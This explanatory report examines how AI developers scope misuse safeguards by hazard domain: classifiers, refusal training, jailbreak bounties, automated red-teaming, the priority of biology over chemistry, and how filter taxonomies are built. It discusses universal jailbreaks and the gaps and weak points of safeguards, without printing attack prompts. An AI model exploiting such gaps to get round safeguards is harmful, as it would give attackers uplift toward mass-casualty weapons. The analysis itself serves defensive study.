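# How AI misuse safeguards are scoped by hazard domain, and what this means for claims of robustness

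## What are misuse safeguards, hazard domains and robustness claims?

General-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, answer questions on almost any subject, and some answers could help a person do serious harm. A misuse safeguard is any measure that stops a user from getting such help. Developers sort threats into classes, called hazard domains, and design and test safeguards for each domain as a unit. They build their strongest safeguards around a few of these domains.

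Companies sort hazards into domains differently. Anthropic's December 2025 compliance framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; harmful manipulation; and sabotage and loss of control. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates models on cybersecurity, combined biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. The misuse domains are the categories in which a person intends the harm, while some of the others concern what a model might do on its own.

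A robustness claim is a public statement about how well safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. "Safeguards" may refer to a single safeguard or the whole set, so it helps to know which ones exist when reading such a claim.

### The layers a harmful request passes through

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to turn a pathogen into a weapon. The developer's usage policy forbids the request, and the steps that follow enforce that policy.

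The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline harmful requests of every kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September 2026, reports results for harmful prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. With no other safeguard switched on, 94.67% of the responses gave no help towards the harm.

Many requests, including many in virology and genetic engineering, are dual-use, meaning that the same answer serves legitimate work and could also serve an attacker. For dual-use biology requests, OpenAI trains its models to give something between a refusal and a full answer. According to *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the default for the general public is a high-level explanation, without the step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting that a novice would need.

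The next layer is safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check the user's message (an input classifier) or the model's answer (an output classifier) and can stop the exchange. The method in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts from a written list of allowed and disallowed content, which allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model generates many example prompts and answers from the list, and the developer trains the classifiers on them. Anthropic then tested 10,000 machine-generated prompts designed to get round a model's defences. They succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% with the classifiers in place.

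Newer classifiers also examine the model's internal activations, the numerical states of the network as it works. In the cyber filter on Fable 5.1, a probe uses these activations to screen all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second language model. The filter combines the outputs of the probe and the second model to decide whether to block. On most interfaces, blocked users get an answer from a less capable fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8.

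If the answer gets through, the developer can still find it later by monitoring stored conversations. Because nobody is waiting for a reply, this offline monitoring can use slower and more accurate classifiers than the real-time layer. It finds answers too late to stop them, but it can detect patterns that no single exchange would show. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a system that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of trouble across an account. The developer can then warn the user or, in severe cases, terminate the account. OpenAI says it may also notify the police in egregious biological cases.

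The usage policy, refusal training and account enforcement cover all prohibited uses. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each for one type of violation. For something like spam, the system usually just adds instructions that steer the model's reply, and it stops the reply altogether only in a narrow set of cases. Some domains other than weapons also have specialised tools, such as one that matches uploaded images against databases of known child sexual abuse material.

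The classifiers that block answers outright, which developers test hardest, cover only particular domains. Anthropic first deployed them in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, under a tier of protection called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to a footnote in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they were at first "focused exclusively on biological weapons". By September 2026 the additional safeguards on Fable 5.1 also covered cybersecurity. Other measures that support the classifiers are domain-specific too. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists rewards of up to $26,000 for people who report ways to defeat the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) defences, outside contractors who watch black markets for such methods, and exemptions for vetted users with a legitimate need. The safeguards against fraud include refusal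 training, monitoring and possible bans, but none of these additional measures.

### Thresholds, threat models and uplift

A developer adds the extra layers when a model reaches a capability threshold, the level at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon.

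OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology resembles CB-1. The next level up is "Critical". GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach it in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) links that rating to significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is often a matter of judgement. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but activated it because its tests could no longer rule that out.

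Each threshold is based on a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. The ASL-3 threat model concerns a person with basic scientific training who attempts a process that takes weeks or months, requires a lot of knowledge and often fails at one or more bottleneck steps. Anthropic expects such a person to need "substantial and persistent guidance", amounting to dozens of queries. It developed the threat model with outside specialists, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and withholds the details to avoid encouraging attempts. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from checking the assumptions behind the safeguards.

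Misuse safeguards are meant to limit uplift, the extra ability a model gives someone beyond what they could do with other tools. Uplift is relative to a baseline, and Anthropic alone uses at least three baselines.

- The ASL-3 safeguards report compares attackers with a world in which they had only the tools of 2023.
- In its draft scheme for grading the severity of cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic takes the tools available on the day of assessment. Getting a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw would have counted as serious in December 2021, when supposedly no other tool could find it, and counts for nothing now that every scanner detects it.
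- In a threat intelligence report on real abuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) asks how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, in speed, scale and depth.

Once rival models have caught up, a model's uplift shrinks towards zero if the baseline is updated to include them but stays large if the baseline is fixed in 2023, even though the model's answers haven't changed.

### Jailbreaks, and why the universal kind matters most

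A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful questions in a domain, so an attacker does not need to find a new one for each question.

Testers differ on how many questions a jailbreak must answer to count as universal. In the first bounty test of Constitutional Classifiers, the jailbreak had to produce detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one that did, though 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. In February 2025, a public challenge used eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got answers to all eight, but Anthropic judged only one of their methods universal and a second borderline. By May, the company's working definition of a universal jailbreak had become one that works on the majority of questions within a domain.

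The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, uses "universal jailbreak" to mean a technique that works across a range of categories of harmful request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records such jailbreaks in every system the institute tested. A developer who reports that testers found no universal jailbreak may therefore be describing a different test from AISI's, with a different standard.

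The concern with universal jailbreaks follows from the threat model. If a weapons project needs dozens of answers over several months, a jailbreak that unlocks only one is of little use, because the attacker has to keep finding others. In the February challenge, for example, participants who already had seven of the eight answers needed at least three more hours of active effort to get the last. A universal jailbreak posted on a public forum would spare later attackers that work. Anthropic considers this the most important version of the threat, and notes that such jailbreaks were widely available for most AI models at the time.

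The quality of the answers also matters, which is why Anthropic refers to "highly effective" universal jailbreaks. Its graders scored answers by how many of the relevant technical details they contained. On seven of the eight questions, the successful jailbreaks scored lower on average than a version of the model without safeguards; the widest gap was 6.0 against 9.6. A degraded answer may not give an attacker much uplift. But Anthropic acknowledges that participants moved on as soon as they reached the passing score, so the gap partly reflects where they stopped trying.

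This reasoning depends on the assumption that people need sustained help from the model to cause harm. Anthropic concedes that a non-expert might get a good plan in a short session and carry it out over months without the model. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis because it judged that anyone working for months would gain more from repeated advice. It acknowledges that its protection against these cases is weaker. If its judgement about repeated advice is wrong, narrow jailbreaks matter much more than the design of the safeguards implies.

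### Scope has more dimensions than domain

The scope of a safeguard or a test is the set of cases it is meant to cover. The hazard domain is the most visible part of that scope, but a safeguard for a domain can exclude much of that domain.

Safeguards are also scoped by type of content. The ASL-3 measures are not meant to stop a user from learning a single commonly available fact, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, though they often do. In cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 will search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not.

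Scope also depends on the attacker and on the type and length of the attack. A safeguard designed around CB-1 is meant to stop a person with basic training rather than an expert team. Anthropic says in its ASL-3 announcement that the deployment measures are not aimed at non-universal jailbreaks. A separate security standard covers theft of the model.

Attackers' tools change as well. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that an automated red-teaming system, which searches for jailbreaks without a human operator, had matched or beaten the best human bounty submission in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers. The system took one to two days per result, while the bounty had run for weeks to months. Evidence that skilled people needed a long time to break a classifier therefore does not show that an attacker with such a system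 would need as long.

Safeguards also vary between products built on the same model. Fable 5.1's harmless-response rate was 94.67% for the bare model, which developers connect to, and 99.53% on the consumer site claude.ai, where Anthropic adds standing safety instructions to every conversation. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. Safeguards can also be missing, by oversight or choice, from channels that the public never sees. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026.

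A robustness claim also depends on which version was tested. The red-teaming for the 2025 safeguards report tested earlier classifiers than the ones Anthropic deployed. The deployed classifiers were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. A test may also cover only one layer of the safeguards. The jailbreak evaluation in the GPT-5.6 system card deliberately leaves out the production classifiers, so its scores apply to the trained model, not the service people use.

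The release of Claude Opus 4 shows why any claim of robustness has to start by naming the hazard domain. The model had refusal training for both biological and chemical weapons, but its real-time classifiers were built for biological weapons and none was designed for chemical ones. Yet Anthropic described its measures as "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's CBRN-related capabilities as a whole. Its use of "robust" also allowed for some jailbreaks, since it expected highly effective, publicly known universal ones to be available on up to one day in every five to ten.

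A claim that a model is robust is therefore incomplete unless it names the domain, and robustness can differ greatly between domains. According to AISI figures in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), finding a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

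## Why do developers guard biology more strongly than chemistry and other domains?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the new classifiers covered only biological ones. Anthropic was considering extending them to some of the other threats, but judged that the model already met the required standard.

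The standard left room for this because it required safeguards that were robust to persistent misuse attempts but set no numerical target. In its safeguards report, Anthropic took the requirement to mean that it should identify the most prominent and likely routes to a CBRN weapon and put significant obstacles in their way. It rejected a stricter interpretation, under which it would have to guard even very unlikely routes, because it thought the burden would be out of proportion to the benefits. It believed that its assumptions about attackers, including the kind of weapon they would pursue, were "highly likely to capture the bulk of the risk", but acknowledged that its protection was weaker against other approaches to CBRN weapons.

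The biology-only scope therefore depends on a judgement about where most of the risk lies. Anthropic's reports and one interview give several reasons for this judgement.

### The case for putting biology first

The main reason is that a single biological attack could kill far more people. A chemical weapon harms the people it reaches, so the quantity released limits the damage, whereas a contagious pathogen multiplies in each person it infects and can then pass to others. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, unlike an attack with a weapon whose effects stay local. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that most other things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID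 had killed millions.

OpenAI also ranks biology above chemistry but acts on the ranking differently. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts biological and chemical weapons in a single category and commits the company to building safeguards against both. OpenAI prioritizes tests of biological capability because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses those tests to decide whether a model has reached a threshold for the whole category. The safeguards therefore cover chemistry too, but a model that was unusually good at chemistry and ordinary at biology might not trigger them.

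The argument from severity does not apply to all of biology. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, and ricin, a poison found in castor beans, does not reproduce. The most harm a weapon made from either could do is closer to that of a chemical weapon than to that of a pandemic. Kaplan acknowledged to Perrigo that some bioweapons might kill people without causing a pandemic, and said Anthropic was not trying to block every misuse of that kind. It wanted to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" ones. The first classifiers therefore covered less than the phrase "biological weapons" suggests.

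Severity matters only if an attack is feasible, and Anthropic argues that biological attacks are becoming more feasible. Synthetic DNA has become cheaper, suppliers sell standardised reagent kits, and basic molecular biology equipment is easy to buy. These things used to be harder to get, which Anthropic calls a "passive" defence. As materials become easier to obtain, attackers are held back more by missing knowledge, which a language model can supply.

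Another reason is that classifiers are well suited to the long, failure-prone projects in Anthropic's threat model, because an attacker who keeps coming back for help has to get past them each time. This supports guarding biology but is a weaker reason for leaving chemistry out, because Anthropic described all the CBRN threats it had prioritised as long and failure-prone, without saying how biology and chemistry compare. The outside specialists it mentioned had experience in biosecurity.

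Anthropic has some experimental evidence that a model can help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. It gave volunteers up to two days to write such a plan. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Those written with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and contained far fewer critical failures. A similar experiment in 2023, using the models of that time, found no statistically significant difference.

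The evidence from laboratories was much thinner. In 2024 Anthropic ran a trial in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no sign that Claude helped. Both groups did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that practical skill may be less of a barrier than many people think. Anthropic acknowledged that a trial of eight people doing simple tasks cannot settle the matter.

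An outside review, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), examined what eight AI companies had disclosed about testing their models for biological risk and found that four had disclosed nothing. Ho and Berg concluded that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. Written questions cannot measure the manual skill that people acquire by doing experiments, and the tests barely examined whether an attacker could get access to a suitable laboratory. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating its stronger safeguards, because the tests showed that the danger was plausible and could not rule it out. Models have improved a great deal since then, but higher scores on written tests would still not measure manual skill or access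 to a laboratory.

This evidence bears on whether biology deserves protection, but it doesn't show that chemistry deserves less, because nobody ran the same trial with chemical weapons.

Anthropic's remaining reasons concern the drawbacks of safeguards. A classifier with a narrow target blocks fewer harmless requests. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic had tried to keep the measures from making Claude less useful to legitimate users. Perrigo pointed out that a less helpful model would also be less competitive commercially. Extending the safeguards to chemistry would probably block many more harmless requests. Toxic and reactive substances are part of everyday work in farming, manufacturing and medicine, so many ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones.

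A narrow safeguard may also be harder to break, because fewer people have a reason to try. If a classifier blocks only a few applications, most users never run into it, and the few with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption. Anthropic expected this to limit the incentive to discover jailbreaks, but offered no measurements. The argument is plausible for pandemic pathogens, which very few people need to ask about in detail, but it is weaker when a developer adds more domains. A cyber filter, for example, interrupts some of the work of security professionals, who have a reason to get round it and the skills to do so.

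Finally, a narrow system may be quicker to release, because each extra domain needs its own threat model, examples and expert reviewers. Anthropic does not give speed as a reason, but its timetable is consistent with it. In October 2024, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company planned its new safeguards with CBRN technologies as a whole in mind. Seven months later it launched them for biology alone. It said it wanted protections in place before they were strictly necessary, so that it could start improving them. Speed is a weak explanation for leaving out chemistry, because Anthropic had already built and publicly tested a prototype classifier for chemical weapons, although turning that prototype into a product would still have taken work.

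### The case for guarding chemistry as well

Terrorists have used chemical weapons but have never started a pandemic, so a developer that went by the historical record would guard chemistry more strongly than biology. In 1995, members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

Aum's history also suggests a reason to guard biology more strongly than chemistry. The group succeeded with chemical weapons long before language models existed, but its attempts at biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone. If safeguards are there to limit uplift, they matter most where people would otherwise fail, as Aum did with biology. But Aum had trained chemists and the money to build a production plant. Someone working alone has neither, and a model that could stand in for the chemists might provide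 a lot of uplift in chemistry as well. The case shows that a rich and organised group could make chemical weapons without AI, but not that the novice in Anthropic's threat model could easily do the same.

A chemical attack might also require less guidance, which would be a problem for Anthropic's position. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker when an attacker needs only a little help, and weaker again when the weapon is of a kind it has not focused on. A simple chemical attack could fall under both exceptions. Anthropic responds that such threats are less likely than the ones it chose, but admits it is uncertain about their relative likelihood. A defender of the narrow scope could add that an attack needing only a few answers probably depends on information available elsewhere, so blocking the model would achieve little. This argument holds for isolated facts but is less convincing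 for advice that combines scattered facts and corrects a beginner's mistakes.

One case suggests that a determined amateur can learn difficult chemistry alone. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) describes a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The paper uses the case to argue that developers should not rely on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words, as a barrier to biological weapons. Whether the case applies to biology is open to question, since growing a virus and making an explosive require different skills. It more directly supports guarding chemistry and explosives, which Anthropic left out.

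Someone who wants to kill many people may also not care which weapon they use, so if a classifier blocks questions about pathogens, they can ask about chemicals instead. With Claude Opus 4, the obstacles in chemistry were the model's refusals and the risk that monitoring would later expose the account. The usual reply is that moving an attacker from a possible pandemic to a local attack is still a large gain, but that depends on how likely the pandemic was.

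### How the ranking depends on the worst case

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much the expected harm depends on that likelihood. Suppose that AI models without special safeguards add a 2% chance each year of a successful chemical attack, and that such an attack kills 50 people. The expected harm is 0.02 × 50, or one death a year.

Suppose they also add a 0.1% chance each year of a successful biological attack. Of these attacks, 99% kill 20 people and 1% cause a pandemic that kills 5 million. The expected harm is then 0.001 × (0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 5,000,000), or about 50 deaths a year. That is 50 times the expected harm from chemistry, even though a chemical attack is 20 times more likely.

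If only one in 10,000 biological attacks becomes a pandemic, their expected harm drops to about half a death a year, and chemistry is the more serious threat.

| Invented scenario | Added yearly chance of an attack | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack killing 50 | 2% | 1 |
| Biological attack, 1 in 100 becomes a pandemic | 0.1% | about 50 |
| Biological attack, 1 in 10,000 becomes a pandemic | 0.1% | about 0.5 |

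With these figures, the two domains have equal expected deaths when about one biological attack in 5,100 becomes a pandemic. Nearly all the expected deaths in the second row come from an event with a yearly chance of one in 100,000. Far too few biological attacks are on record to tell whether the true share that become pandemics is one in 100 or one in 10,000, so the ranking has to come from expert judgement about the extreme case. Anthropic says that solid real-world statistics cannot put a number on the risk, and writes in its essay on biorisk that its staff disagree about how large the risk is and whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully.

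The same figures can be used to test the reply to the switching objection. Suppose a classifier stops every biological attack, but all the would-be attackers turn to chemistry, where they are ten times as likely to succeed. They add a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 50, or half an expected death a year. If one biological attack in 100 would have become a pandemic, the classifier prevents 50 expected deaths a year, and switching hardly matters. If the share is one in 10,000, the classifier prevents only about half an expected death a year, and switching cancels almost the whole benefit. The reply therefore depends on the same uncertain estimate as the original ranking.

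Some people will find it reasonable to give a small chance of millions of deaths this much weight. A sceptic can object that this method would put almost any threat first if someone assigned it a bad enough worst case. The case for putting biology first is stronger than most, because natural pandemics show that a pathogen can kill millions of people, although they don't show how often a pathogen made by an amateur would.

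Even a reliable ranking would show only which domain to protect first. In the second row of the table, chemistry is far behind biology but still accounts for one expected death a year. A chemical classifier would be worth having if it prevented enough of that harm without placing too great a burden on ordinary users. The argument for excluding chemistry altogether has to rest on that burden, because lower severity alone doesn't justify it.

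### Which domains current frameworks name

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, and version 3.4, from July, was still the latest on its policy page in early December (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI still uses its April 2025 framework. In a separate document on legal compliance from May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

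| Framework | Weapons and other misuse | Risks from the AI itself, or from faster AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy before the rewrite (version 2.2, May 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | AI research and development |
| Anthropic's policy after the rewrite (version 3.4, July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
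| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI's compliance framework (May 2026) | CBRN; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation | Loss of control |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The EU code specifies the same four risks, and Anthropic's compliance framework of December 2025 covers them under slightly different names. Both companies therefore have one list for regulators and a shorter or differently arranged list for their own decisions. Both include radiological and nuclear weapons in their regulatory lists, but neither has an internal threshold for them.

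Other developers share the focus on biology. Anthropic reviewed frontier developers' safety frameworks as of July 2025, using a collection kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Every framework, including those from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, mentioned biological risk. However, a mention does not show that a company has built or tested a biological classifier.

To put a domain on its main list, OpenAI must be able to describe a plausible way for AI to cause severe harm in that domain and to measure whether models are approaching the necessary ability. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the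 tools of 2021. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly inspired these criteria.

Cybersecurity can qualify through economic damage, even if an attack kills nobody. Nuclear and radiological weapons do not currently qualify. OpenAI keeps them on a secondary list of research subjects and says any response would involve the US government because much of the relevant information is classified. A company that cannot lawfully see the key information will have trouble building a test around it, so the omission need not mean that OpenAI considers a nuclear attack less harmful than a chemical one.

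Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats chemical and biological weapons equally, but biological weapons are more likely to meet its severity requirements. The threshold for known weapons applies only to those with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and the threshold for novel weapons applies to those that could have consequences at least as bad as COVID-19. It is hard to think of a chemical weapon that a small team could use to cause that much harm, and an attack on the scale of Aum Shinrikyo's would fall well short.

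Anthropic's written commitment to chemical safeguards is nevertheless firmer than it was in 2025. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach the chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Those protections include classifiers. But public testing still centres on biology. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bounty hunters combined. In October it announced that its automated red-teaming system had met the goal. The bounties used for comparison ran from April to September and tested the biological-weapons classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

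The policy is also a poor guide to which domains get classifiers. In 2025 it covered four kinds of weapon, but the classifiers covered only one. By September 2026 Anthropic had a cyber classifier on Claude Fable 5.1, although the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's list matches its concerns about cyber more closely. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out its highest level of cyber capability in the forthcoming Astra model. That level is part of OpenAI's framework, so the company had already set out the consequences of such a finding.

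### Explosives and conventional attacks

None of the lists in the table has a separate category for explosives, firearms or the planning of ordinary terrorist attacks, though these include the methods that terrorists use most. OpenAI's criteria, which put pandemics at the top, may explain the omission. People could build bombs without AI in 2021, and a typical bombing does not kill thousands.

Kaplan's own example shows the difficulty. He wanted to keep AI from helping "a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh" make a far more destructive weapon. McVeigh's truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, more than the 10 or 100 deaths Kaplan gave for most non-biological attacks, and the frameworks do not single out that class of weapon.

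Some counter-terrorism specialists regard this as a serious gap. Terrorist groups spend much of their time on tasks such as choosing targets, avoiding detection and organising people, and tests built around CBRN and cyber will miss most of this. The specialists also object that the lists' priorities direct money and attention to rare catastrophes while familiar kinds of attack continue. Misuse in these areas is already happening. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) includes conventional weapons development among seven kinds of harmful activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

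That report also provides part of the answer to the critics. Anthropic found and stopped this activity even though its scaling policy has no threshold for conventional weapons. Usage policies, refusal training, monitoring and account bans still apply to domains left off the list. Anthropic says that its scaling policy covers only catastrophic risks and that its usage policy addresses others. But safeguards against conventional attacks lack a public commitment to a particular standard of protection, along with the bounties and regular testing that come with one, so outsiders have much less to go on when judging how well those safeguards work.

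Blocking classifiers would be easier to extend to some of these areas than to others. Instructions for making explosives, like those for chemical weapons, have recognisable technical content, but attack planning often does not. An event organiser, a journalist and an attacker could all use the same words to ask about crowd sizes, building entrances or police response times. A classifier that examined one exchange at a time would have to block many innocent people or let most of the planning through. Account-level monitoring is more likely to tell these users apart, but only after the model has answered.

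## How is a dual-use taxonomy built and turned into a working filter?

A developer that wants to prevent biological misuse has to decide which biology questions its model should answer. Most are harmless, and many of the worrying ones come from people who develop vaccines or study infections. The developer therefore writes a taxonomy, which sorts requests and answers into classes to allow, limit or block, and trains the model and its classifiers to apply it.

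OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes this work step by step. ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, was the first release OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology and chemistry.

### From threat scenarios to content classes

OpenAI started with attackers and only later turned to content. Working with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, it described who might attempt an attack, what resources they would have, which biological agent they might choose and how much harm could follow. It concentrated on scenarios that were plausible with current science, involved serious harm and gave AI a central role. OpenAI identified two routes this way. In one, a novice acquires or makes a known biological threat and uses it, which matches OpenAI's High threshold. In the other, which the outside experts added, the model helps an existing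 expert.

OpenAI then mapped the whole process in what it calls a weaponisation lifecycle. The map follows an attacker who obtains or modifies a known respiratory virus and lists dozens of tactics and techniques across the phases. For each one, OpenAI considered how the attacker might use a model, for example to explain a method, interpret a failed experiment or carry out a task online.

OpenAI then picked out the steps that mattered most. A step is critical if it meets three conditions:

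- an attacker who fails at it has to give up or loses a lot of time;
- it is common to several kinds of attacker, such as states, terrorist groups and individuals;
- AI would give central help with it.

A semi-critical step is also common, and AI helps with it, but some attackers could manage without it.

The map can go out of date because a step that every attacker has to complete is not critical if models are of little use for it, and a new model might be more useful. OpenAI says it will revisit its assumptions as models improve and if outside conditions change, such as the number and regulation of laboratories that run experiments for remote customers.

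OpenAI wrote its biological threat taxonomy from this analysis. The table gives the three classes that OpenAI describes as the most important. The programme for vetted users was still being built when the card appeared.

| Class | What it covers | Answer for the public | Answer for vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help with real weapons processes that is unlikely to have a legitimate use, such as evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders | Refusal | Refusal |
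| High-risk dual-use biology | Help that meaningfully enables someone to design, modify, propagate, stabilise or deploy a self-replicating biological agent | A high-level answer without actionable detail | A detailed answer |
| Low-risk dual-use biology | General explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work, computational research or the purchase of materials | A normal answer | A normal answer |

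Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, compares the classes to a traffic light, but a single subject can fall under all three colours. In passaging, for example, researchers grow a virus repeatedly in cells or animals. An explanation of what passaging is would be low-risk, a working laboratory protocol would be high-risk, and advice on hiding the purchase of the virus from a supplier's checks would be weaponization.

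The two dual-use classes depend on what an answer would enable, whatever the user's reason for asking. OpenAI says that high-risk dual-use biology includes work on vaccines and treatments. Ignoring the user's reason is sensible because a model usually can't verify it, but it means a vaccine researcher without special access gets the same limited answer as anyone else.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI keeps the details of its threat model private, so outsiders cannot check whether every critical step falls into a restricted class.

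OpenAI trains the model on the taxonomy, builds the real-time monitor around it and uses it to find accounts that need human review. To test the training alone, OpenAI used difficult prompts written by red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. ChatGPT agent gave a safe response to 87.9% of them, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI had not rated High. Training alone still left 12.1% of the prompts without a safe response, so OpenAI also needed a monitor.

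### Anthropic's constitution and its synthetic examples

Anthropic's counterpart to this taxonomy is a "constitution", the written list of allowed and disallowed content behind its classifiers. For the biological classifiers it launched in May 2025, Anthropic identified prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that could be permissible but are relevant to its threat models. The third category resembles OpenAI's high-risk dual-use class but seems to serve a different purpose. OpenAI's model gives a special kind of answer to requests in that class. Anthropic's classifier can only block an exchange or let it through, so examples from the third category presumably help it learn where the boundary lies.

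The biological constitution is not public, but Anthropic published one for its research prototype on chemical weapons. The harmful half combines the most tightly controlled chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention with stages of assistance: acquisition, production, formulation, and weaponization and delivery. A conversation has to match both a chemical and a stage. A separate rule covers attempts to get around export controls and supplier checks.

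The harmless half is much longer. It includes everyday chemistry, such as cooking, batteries and school experiments, and subjects unrelated to chemistry. It also includes plainly harmful requests, such as asking how to make a bomb or write ransomware, which Anthropic labelled "harmless" for training because this classifier was meant to detect only chemical weapons. A low score therefore means that a request is outside the classifier's scope, and the request may still be harmful.

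Anthropic turns these few pages into training examples in five steps.

1. A model without refusal training writes requests that cover all the categories.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to those requests.
3. Another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
4. Anthropic creates variations by translating and rewording the examples and by adding known styles of jailbreak.
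5. It trains the classifiers on the results, together with a pool of ordinary harmless conversations.

The trained classifier scores each exchange, and Anthropic sets the blocking cut-off to catch the most attacks while keeping false positives below fixed limits. This is why adding examples from the harmless half of the constitution improved robustness by over 40%. If a classifier wrongly flags cookery as weapons chemistry, the developer has to set a lenient cut-off to avoid blocking too many people, and more attacks get through. If it can distinguish harmless chemistry, the developer can set a stricter cut-off.

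Anthropic also found that models already trained to refuse harmful requests made worse classifiers than models without that training. It suspects that the safety-trained models had learned to treat, for example, all discussion of explosives as harmful, whereas the constitution covered only chemical weapons. Earlier safety training therefore appears to make it harder to teach a classifier a narrow scope.

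The main advantage of the method is speed, since the developer can respond to a changed threat model by editing the constitution and generating new examples. The weakness is that if the constitution omits a stage of assistance, the generated examples will probably contain little of it, and a test set produced from the same constitution may not reveal the gap.

### Why a list of dangerous substances is not enough

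Governments have kept lists of dangerous chemicals and organisms for decades, and Anthropic's prototype shows how a developer can reuse one. Four of these lists are especially relevant.

| List | What is on it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention schedules | Toxic chemicals and their precursors, in three groups. Schedule 1 has few uses outside weapons; industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities | Declarations, inspections and limits on production and trade |
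| US select agents | Pathogens and toxins that pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants | Rules on who may possess, use and transfer them |
| Australia Group control lists | Chemical precursors, pathogens, toxins and equipment for making or handling them | Export licensing, coordinated among the member countries |
| US policy on dual-use research of concern (2012 version) | Fifteen pathogens and toxins, combined with seven kinds of experiment | Review of research that the government funds |

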